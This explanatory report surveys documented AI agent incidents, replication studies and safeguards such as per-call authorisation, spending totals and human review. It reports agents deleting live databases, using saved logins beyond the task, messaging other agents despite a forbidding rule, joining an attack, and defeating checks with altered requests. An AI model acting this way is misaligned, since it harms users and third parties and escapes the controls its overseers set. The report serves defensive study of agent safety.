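One incident can belong in several rows. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, was both a destructive change and a use of a valid token beyond its purpose. *The CASE Framework* (2026) sorts 62 documented agent failures by the part of the system that failed, and 51 of them needed a second label.

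### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a source they could open and a sentence quoted from it. They set aside 52 leads that lacked this support. One curator labelled the records. A second reviewer checked them all but could see the existing labels, so nobody has measured whether two people would independently label the cases the same way.

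A record counts as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, which is true of 184 of the 487. But the registry also covers physical machines, attacks on AI systems, and people who acted on what an AI wrote. The group closest to the agents in this report is the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted. Of these, 81, or 24%, involved realised harm. How the events became public explains most of that figure:

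| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or misuse in practice | 56 | 44 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| A researcher reported a weakness to the vendor | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers staged a demonstration | 78 | 1 |

The 24% is therefore low mainly because researchers contributed 242 of the 336 records. In the whole registry, 92 failures had no adversary, and 87 of those caused harm. Only 38 of the 92 are in the table, and most of the others involve physical machines, so 92 overstates how many software agent failures in the registry happened without an adversary.

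The records can't give a failure rate because nobody counts how many tasks agents carry out. The registry also gives a campaign one record however many victims it has, so a theft on the scale of Salesloft Drift would count the same as one lost database. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't mention how any safeguard performed, so the registry can't show which safeguards work.

The numbers also depend heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that site, the share of records with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest publishers it rises to 40%. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Enkrypt AI sells security for agents, so this caution goes against its commercial interest.

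Comparisons within the registry can mislead in the same way. Fully autonomous agents caused harm in 54% of the records about them, and assistants in 8%. But 33 of the 59 records on fully autonomous agents came from actual use, compared with 7 of the 83 on assistants. Researchers often test assistants, and almost all of their findings are demonstrations.

A yearly trend would have the same problem, because press attention, laws and researchers' tools change from year to year, and the 2026 data end in early September. Kumar and colleagues point to a precedent in aviation, where NASA warns that reports from its voluntary reporting system cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend.

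The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Each of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known test set, includes an attacker's instruction, so a company that relied on it alone would never test for failures that happen without an attacker.

### How ROGUE-AI tests a report

An incident report usually gives a cause for the harm, such as a shared database, but it can't show that the harm would not have happened without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding incidents as tests. They first compared 253 reports with the most detailed source available for each. They had to correct details in 76, usually a number, a date or the name of a model, and found that 2 contradicted their sources. One of these had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's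 investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Catalogue entries can also be out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage, but Railway later recovered the data.

For 96 of the incidents, ROGUE-AI then built 108 replications, offline copies of the situation with invented data. Nearly every replication has a matched control, which is the same situation without the blamed cause. In the replication of the Replit incident, the agent has to fix a broken search, and the project's tests run on the live database. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes the live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. The difference between the two versions estimates the effect of the cause:

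**effect of the blamed cause = share of runs with harm when it is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent**

Five current models each ran every version three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the blamed cause and in at most 1% of control runs. The table breaks down the runs with the cause present:

| Model | All replications | No attacker | Planted instruction | Malicious tool or package |
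|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Every one of these runs contains a hazard that has already caused trouble once, so these rates don't measure how often an agent fails on an ordinary day. The model also mattered less than the situation. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%.

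Wang, Alam and colleagues also say that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but that figure includes successes outside the main runs. In the main runs, the five models reproduced the harm in 57. In 23 more, only an older or weaker model made the mistake. One of these involved a wallet agent that sent cryptocurrency worth about $441,000 instead of a small sum. Another 16 reproduced the harm only after a change, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the product. The last 12 never did, mostly because the reports give little detail about what led the agent to the harmful step.

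### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents that qualified for ROGUE-AI, 72 caused harm in actual use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Only 2 of the 72 involved prompt injection, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. So security research concentrates on prompt injection, while most of the documented harm comes from agents that did their task and missed an ordinary hazard.

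The 62 of 72 is probably on the high side, though. ROGUE-AI counts an event only if an agent's own action caused the harm, so the Drift theft, where the thieves used the tokens themselves, does not qualify. Wang, Alam and colleagues also put 10 attack campaigns in a separate group. A founder who loses a database may write about it the same week, but a thief has no wish to be noticed. Other collections give lower shares:

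- Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, found no attacker in 188 of 344 cases relevant to businesses, or 55%. They published this on the site of the security company Cyera.
- In the Agent Incident Registry, 34 of the 81 harmful records of generative agents had no attacker, or 42%.

Agents can evidently do damage without an attacker, but neither these records nor the replications settle whether mistakes cause more damage than attackers do. For all five models, replications without an attacker caused more harm than those with planted instructions, but malicious tools and packages caused the most. With all kinds of attack combined, the harm rate was 13% to 37%, compared with 20% to 31% without an attacker.

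In the runs that caused harm, the agent rarely seemed to recognise the danger. Wang, Alam and colleagues had a model read 164 such runs by two of the agents. In 64 of them, a tool result had already shown the hazard, but the agent acted without ever calling it a hazard. They then added a note after each tool result in the replications that the models failed most often, where 85% to 98% of runs had caused harm. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would wipe the live database, cut harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. Harm stayed at 83% or more with a note of the same length about something else, and at 67% to 80% with a repeat of the user's rule.

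That is a strong result, but somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning. A retailer that knew its tests ran on the live database would do better to separate the tests from that database.

### What the defences achieved

Wang, Alam and colleagues also ran about half the replications with defences from the original report or the vendor's fix. For some of these, they wrote a variant that tried to get around the defence with a different form of the same harmful action. The table adds up the runs of all five models.

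| Defence | How it works | Runs with harm | Runs with harm in the altered form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Rules for the agent, marks on text from outside, or a second model that watches its actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools | Lists of allowed actions, narrower logins, spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation | A simulated user approves only what the task asked for | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
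| Data-flow tracking | Software follows where data came from and limits where it can go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The defences ran on different replications, so the rows are not a strict ranking, but harm was more common in the altered form for all three defences tested on one. Many of the tool checks recognised an action by its form. One, in a workspace with several agents, scanned outgoing messages for account balances, and the altered request got past it by asking for the balances as an attachment. In another replication, a tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the system compared the tool's full description with the approved one at every call.

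Confirmation has the best record, but the simulated user is a better reviewer than most people because it never tires and knows exactly what the task asked for. Grigorev was watching when he let Claude Code run the command that deleted his course platform. Confirmation can also hinder the work. GPT-5.6 Luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than with no defence (94 of 234), although the other four models finished a larger share.

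### Limits of the replications

The most serious limit is that a replication may not match the event. Information Age reported that OpenAI's agent ran commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. In ROGUE-AI's version, the browser had a saved sign-in, and the models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of the 30 control runs. This shows that current models will readily use a login they come across, but it doesn't explain how the agent got into Medicare.

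The situations were simulated, and all the models ran in one simple program. Wang, Alam and colleagues tried ten of the destructive cases in two real products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, all from a single case in which the agent copied placeholder files and then deleted the originals. In the Replit case, both products stopped and asked for permission. A company that uses these products may therefore see fewer such accidents than the 18% to 33% range suggests.

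The replications also have smaller problems. Seven lack a clean control, so part of the difference in harm may come from the control itself. Agents built most of the test material, and when a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions, the two versions agreed on only 6. Three runs per model is a small sample, but 15 replications run 30 more times with GPT-5.6 Luna gave consistent results, and their controls never caused harm.

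### What people could still stop or undo

Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. They drew the cases from two public databases with 3,754 records in total and found 12 kinds of failure, several of which can apply to one case. They also separated low autonomy, where a person takes part in each step, from high autonomy, where the agent works alone between a few points of contact. High autonomy accounts for 242 of the 695. Four of the twelve kinds bear most directly on permissions:

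| Failure | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had asked for | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody had time to stop the action | 60 | 54 |
| A permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
| Nobody could undo the harm or put it right | 42 | 20 |

All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, so giving an agent less autonomy changes the form failures take more than it prevents them. Failures can also harm people who have never dealt with the agent or its user. In one case, an agent trying out a booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

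Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of these numbers, because the numbers reflect only reported incidents. When they sampled 280 of the records they had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 are missing. Many of the 695 records in the collection involve chatbots that only talk, such as companions that encouraged an unhealthy attachment. The researchers also present the Financial Times account of Amazon's coding agent Kiro as fact, although Amazon disputes it.

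### Is the risk growing?

Two collections of incidents show opposite trends. ROGUE-AI includes 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77. *The CASE Framework* counts 37 failures in 2025 and 11 in the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 19 a year, or half the 2025 number. It still describes failures as accelerating, because more than three quarters of its cases are from the last year and a half. The two trends can't both reflect a change in how dangerous agents are, so at least one comes from the way the researchers collected their cases.

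Incident collections can depend heavily on a few publishers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 24 of them from public documents. Of those 24, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's agents may be no worse than others, since a company that publishes nothing would not appear. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

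Even a true rise in incidents would not mean each task had become riskier. According to Anthropic, downloads of MCP's developer kits quadrupled during 2026. If agent use grew as fast, twice as many incidents would mean the risk per task had halved. The total harm would still have doubled, which matters to the people harmed, but a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the risk per task.

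The evidence on systems with several agents is thinner still:

- ROGUE-AI's catalogue places 8 of its 199 incidents, or 4%, in a multi-agent setting. This is probably an undercount, because each incident gets only one setting, and a case with several coding agents may appear under coding.
- *The CASE Framework* puts 7 of its 62 failures, or 11%, in the layer that covers coordination between agents, but this layer includes a backlog of confirmation requests, which a single agent could also cause.
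- Kumar and colleagues have a label for multi-agent systems in their registry but do not report how many records carry it.

These numbers are too small to establish a trend. If a catalogue had 12 multi-agent cases over two years and the risk stayed the same, there would be a 19% chance that at least 8 of them fell in the second year. So a doubling from 4 to 8 would look alarming but could easily be luck.

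The replications provide better evidence that these systems are vulnerable. Seven of the nine multi-agent replications clearly confirmed the reported cause, compared with 32 of all 108 replications. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in supposedly separate test environments used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ROGUE-AI recreated only the first step, in which agents start to use a channel they were not assigned. It gave 70 agents tasks that half of them could not finish without a missing key. One line in their settings listed a message board, and 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests for help there. When the line listed something else, none did. In another version, 39 of 50 stuck agents posted even though a rule forbade messages to other agents.

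The claim that multi-agent risk is growing therefore rests mainly on a forecast about deployment. Reid and colleagues argue that agents will increasingly deal with agents from other organisations, beyond the reach of any one company's controls. This is plausible, and since they found few such systems in use, we would expect few recorded incidents at this stage. The OECD's *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026) similarly classifies harm from interacting agents as a hazard shown in tests, not yet an incident, although an AI system wrote that classification.

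Incident reporting may improve. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, for participating companies to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of them. That would make the list of incidents more complete, but calculating an incident rate would also require the companies to publish how many tasks their agents carry out and how many of those tasks involve more than one agent.

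## Checks before an action takes effect

In many of the recorded incidents, the agent's login allowed the harmful action and nothing checked that action before it happened. A company can add a check when the agent calls a tool, keep a running total of what its agents have done, ask a person to approve the action, or delay its effect.

### Access to a tool and approval of a payment

The retailer decides once whether its payment agent may use the refund tool. Each refund request then requires a separate decision about whether that amount may go to that card. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the first decision capability gating and the second per-call authorisation.

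Tools usually also check the form of a request, for example that the amount is a number. But a thief's account number has the same form as a supplier's. If the retailer checks only the tool and the form, the language model in effect approves its own payments.

### One refund through ScopeGate

ScopeGate, a program by Mellafe Zuvic, authorises each tool call separately. It sits between the agent and its tools and applies rules the company's staff wrote, without consulting a language model. The retailer might set three rules for refunds. The payment reference must belong to a purchase the signed-in customer made in the last 60 days. The amount may not exceed $200. The request must carry a key, which is a code that lets the payment provider recognise a repeat of the same refund.

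The table follows the correct refund for the coffee machine and a muddled one with an extra zero.

| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | Refund of $180 | Refund of $1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The rules list this tool | Passes | Passes |
| Authorisation | The payment reference is on the customer's list | Passes | Passes |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a real number between 0 and 200 | Passes | Refused |
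| Duplicate check | The request carries a key | Passes | Not reached |
| Default refusal | Nothing goes ahead unless it has passed every stage | Allowed | Not reached |

If planted text had swapped the payment reference for a stranger's, ScopeGate would have refused the request at the authorisation stage. It also refuses requests when the check fails with an error. An earlier version checked only whether the amount was too high, so it let through "NaN" ("not a number"), which is not higher than anything.

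The rules help only if the agents cannot change them, so Mellafe Zuvic requires that no rule or list come from a model's output, even indirectly. The retailer could easily break this requirement by building its list of refundable payments from the orders that the records agent marks "refund due", because a misled records agent could then add a payment to the list.

Even with sound rules, a refund of $195 for the $180 machine would pass unless the retailer replaced the general ceiling with the price of the order. For the duplicate check, ScopeGate only confirms that a key is present, and the payment provider has to reject a second request with the same key. If the retailer's software creates a new key for every retry, the customer may get her money back twice.

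### The audit and the tests

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three products for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets. By default, none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks the calls that fail. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the types of action an agent takes, but it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies.

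The audit covers only defaults, not any checks Stripe's own servers may make. To show that the gap has consequences, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain carried it out on a simulated merchant system, while ScopeGate refused the same request.

The tests of ScopeGate were small:

- It refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, such as misspelled tool names and odd number formats.
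- Another language model spent 40 rounds trying to defeat it and learned the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised requests. Nine of the other rounds produced unusable output, and two produced harmless requests.
- Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model, requested an unauthorised payout in 10 of 10 runs, and ScopeGate refused each one.
- It wrongly refused none of 10 legitimate requests.

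Ten legitimate requests are too few to estimate reliably how often the check would wrongly refuse one. A check that wrongly refused one in ten would still allow all ten 35% of the time. Mellafe Zuvic also designed the attacks, wrote the defence and reported the results alone, so someone else needs to repeat the tests. The design is more convincing than the test counts, because a planted sentence cannot alter a list the model cannot access.

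In a separate comparison of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the flagship models. These were attempts in a test, not breaches, but the difference matters because a company with many routine refunds has good reason to choose a cheaper model.

ScopeGate works well for refunds because a refund has a few fields with predictable values. It suits coding agents less well, because a single tool may run any command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

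### Forty permitted payments

ScopeGate's money ceiling applies to one call at a time. If a company limits each payment to 500 euros, 40 payments can move 20,000 euros without breaking the rule. This would take less than an hour at the earlier estimate of 42 payments an hour.

The total is harder to see when several agents make the payments. If four agents make ten payments each, each agent's record shows 5,000 euros, a quarter of the total. Suppose the company meant to spend at most 10,000 euros a day but gave that limit to each agent separately. No agent would reach its limit, but together they would spend twice what the company intended.

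*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this a cumulative sum violation and compares it with structuring, in which someone splits a large transaction into small ones to avoid a legal threshold. A thief may do this deliberately, but agents can also do it by accident, since each payment may have a good reason.

In *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, shared a limit of 20 command runs. In one example, they used about three times as many. Teams exceeded the limit in all five trials, and in four of five when Heng showed them the current count. When the surrounding program kept the count and refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall.

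The test ran each arrangement only five times, and the budget was counted in commands, not money. Still, it suggests that telling payment agents how much remains in the budget is a weak substitute for a program that refuses payments that would exceed it.

### Keeping a shared total

A shared total needs one record that every payment passes through. The record applies this rule:

**already paid + reserved + this payment ≤ limit**

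The reserved amount covers payments that the system has approved but not yet sent. Suppose 400 euros remain and two agents each request 300 at the same time. If the system checked both requests before recording either, both would pass. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, therefore processes no other request between checking the total and reserving the money. It keeps separate totals for the day, week and month.

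*Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a procurement agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. For a payment of $3,800, the system checks the exact transaction, reserves the amount and issues a single-use permission. Six such payments fit within the monthly limit. A seventh would bring the total to $26,600, so the system would refuse it even though $3,800 is under the limit for a single payment.

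A company can also divide the spending limit among its agents in advance, so they don't need to consult a shared record for every payment. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget and can no longer spend that part itself. But if four agents each get 5,000 euros, one may have to refuse an urgent invoice while the other three have plenty left. The software must also reject negative amounts. An early version of Concordat accepted them, so an agent could enlarge its own budget by transferring a negative amount to another agent.

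Both methods become harder to use when payments pass through different systems. The retailer may pay suppliers by card, bank transfer and cryptocurrency, and each provider sees only its own share. Tokens that carry a budget from agent to agent don't solve this. *AIP* (2026) proposes such tokens, but a budget of 50 cents is a ceiling for that token, and the program that checks it doesn't track earlier spending.

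The record also has to show which payments belong together. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that colluding agents can spread payments over several identities and stay within the rules for each. The retailer can link its own four agents fairly easily, but it can't tell whether ten customers who ask for refunds are one person with ten accounts. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions and enforcement at the moment of the call as the two main unsolved problems in authorisation for agents.

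Overlapping rules can also defeat a limit on total spending. Under *AESP*, a payment may go ahead if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so adding a strict policy does not block payments that a looser one still allows.

### Which actions a person should see

A common approach sorts actions into three groups. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a check that first refuses actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The check sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

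The retailer could allow refunds under $200 to the original card and refuse outright any transfer to an account outside the supplier list. A person should review changes to a supplier's account number, because they are rare and a false one would misdirect every later payment to that supplier.

In another example from *Provable Compliance*, two people must approve a batch of bank payments, and both must approve exactly the same file. Otherwise, an agent could change the file after the first approval.

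An action may also look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. A check like ScopeGate's would probably let it through, and so might a person who saw only that request.

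Hossain and colleagues tested what information reviewers need. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups and asked each volunteer to judge 12 requests, half of which were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
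| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help reviewers. It is less certain that arranging it well helps too, because with 20 people per group the gap between the last two rows could be chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of the requests they saw were harmful. In real work harmful requests are rare, and people probably look less carefully.

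### How much one reviewer can do

Reviewing all 1,000 daily payments in the earlier estimate would fill a clerk's whole day, so the company has to choose which ones she checks. At 33.2 seconds per decision, reviewing one payment in twenty would take her 28 minutes.

A queue also forms well before the clerk reaches her limit. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats reviews as a queue with random arrivals. With one reviewer, its formula becomes:

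**average wait = share of time the reviewer is busy ÷ (requests she can handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)**

If a reviewer can handle 100 requests an hour, the average wait is about 5 minutes when 90 arrive each hour and 59 minutes when 99 arrive. *SARC* defines review as too slow once the wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the action without extra cost. If no reviewer can respond in time, the system must refuse the action. That protects the company's money, but a customer with a valid refund request may have to wait until Monday if no one reviews requests over the weekend.

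Sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a system that sent most routine actions to the reviewer, and never against one that sent about a quarter.

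Turan's simulation involved no people. Its result follows from its assumption about how reviewers tire, and the 125 test actions were deliberately difficult. The next step is to test whether real reviewers behave like the simulated one.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

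Anthropic also reports a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which supports Turan's assumption about fatigue. But even the early rate was low, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment.

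Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic, which sells the product, published the comparison when it made the check the default. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in Anthropic's own earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check read too much into the user's words. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (the pull request) as permission to overwrite the PR's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

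A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's message as if it came from the user, so a check of the sub-agent's work alone would find everything authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, and checks the sub-agent's actions again when it returns the result.

People outside software also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these extra actions, while those who saw only the actions a model had picked out approved 46%.

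A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and approved 67% of the extras they were asked about. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules decided little in advance. Some may have wanted the extras, such as the lounge pass, so approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. The approvals still show that an agent can enlarge its own task by asking.

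Many users stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files, and problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

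### Delays, trial runs and read-only access

A company can also limit the damage from an action that passes every check. The estimates below are for the invented company with 1,000 payments a day.

**Staged release** gives a change to a small share of customers before everyone gets it. If a system handles 1,000 payments a day and new payment code goes to 1% of customers on the first day, a fault that affects every payment spoils about 10 payments instead of 1,000. Staged release takes longer, and rare faults still get through. A fault that affects one payment in 500 has only about a 2% chance of appearing among the first 10.

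**Delayed settlement** holds a payment for a while so that someone can cancel it. In the earlier estimate, one payment in 1,000 went wrong and the company lost 200 euros a day. If staff caught half the wrong payments during a one-day hold, the loss would fall to 100 euros a day. But the company would delay 999 correct payments for every wrong one, and its suppliers might object. Holding only payments to new accounts would delay far fewer. For instant transfers and cryptocurrency, the hold has to come before the company sends the money.

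**A dry run** lists what a command would do without doing it. Grigorev now reads the Terraform plan, a dry run that would have listed the course platform for deletion. A dry run only helps if someone reads the list and the command that runs afterwards matches it. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one a coding agent carries out. A dry run of a payment also won't show that the receiving account belongs to a thief.

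**Read-only defaults** let an agent look things up freely but require permission for any change. Anthropic's coding agent can read and search files without asking. In its automatic mode, it can also edit files inside the project, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. The retailer can't simply give its agents the same freedom to read, because its customer records contain private notes such as the one about the surgery. A read-only payment agent also can't pay a refund, so it either stops or adds another request to the clerk's queue.

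An agent in a sandbox makes fewer permission requests because it can act freely there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer requests. However, someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network breaks the isolation. A refund has to leave the sandbox to reach the payment provider, so sandboxing helps programmers more than it helps the retailer.

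Automatic checks also stop some legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues built one that traces where a file's contents came from and blocks an action if it breaks the user's instructions or if the evidence is missing. With one agent, it cut the runs that ended in a harmful action from 52 to 6 of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120 (83.3%). When the system recorded only part of the agent's activity, completion fell to 76.7%. A company with incomplete logs would therefore lose many more legitimate tasks for the same protection.

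### Which control fits which incident

Kumar and colleagues' registry can't show which safeguards work, so the table is a judgement based on how the incidents happened. It assumes that the company has set up each control properly, and it leaves out the narrowed tokens, structured handoffs and hazard warnings from earlier sections.

Two kinds of incident are hard to stop with any of these controls. Someone who steals a credential can call the service directly, as happened with Drift's tokens, and so bypass any check that sits beside the agent. A system can also show data to the wrong party without taking any action that anyone would think to check, as when Copilot returned private code from a stored copy.

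| Control | Incidents it would probably have stopped or limited | Incidents it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Check on every call | An instruction passed between agents, if the wallet that Grok's message reached had a list of permitted recipients. Use of a login beyond the task, if the rules barred publishing screenshots | A stolen credential used directly at the service. The PocketOS deletion, unless the check ran at Railway |
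| Shared running total | A long series of wrong payments, and part of the loss if a thief takes over a payment agent | A single wrong payment under the limit, such as the $31 eggs. Deletions and disclosures |
| Human approval | An unwanted payment, such as the eggs. The deletion of more than 200 emails by an OpenClaw assistant | A destructive change that the person approves, as Grigorev did. Injected text that leaks data without a visible request, as in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
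| Staged release | Faulty code, before it reaches every customer | Destructive changes made directly to live data, as at Replit |
| Delay before the effect | The PocketOS deletion. Wrong payments that someone notices during the hold | Data that someone has already read |
| Dry run | The deletion at DataTalks.Club, if Grigorev had read the list | A payment to a plausible but false account. A stolen credential |
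| Read-only default | Purchases, deletions and publishing by an agent that has no other login to use | Private data in an answer, or in a web address that the agent requests |
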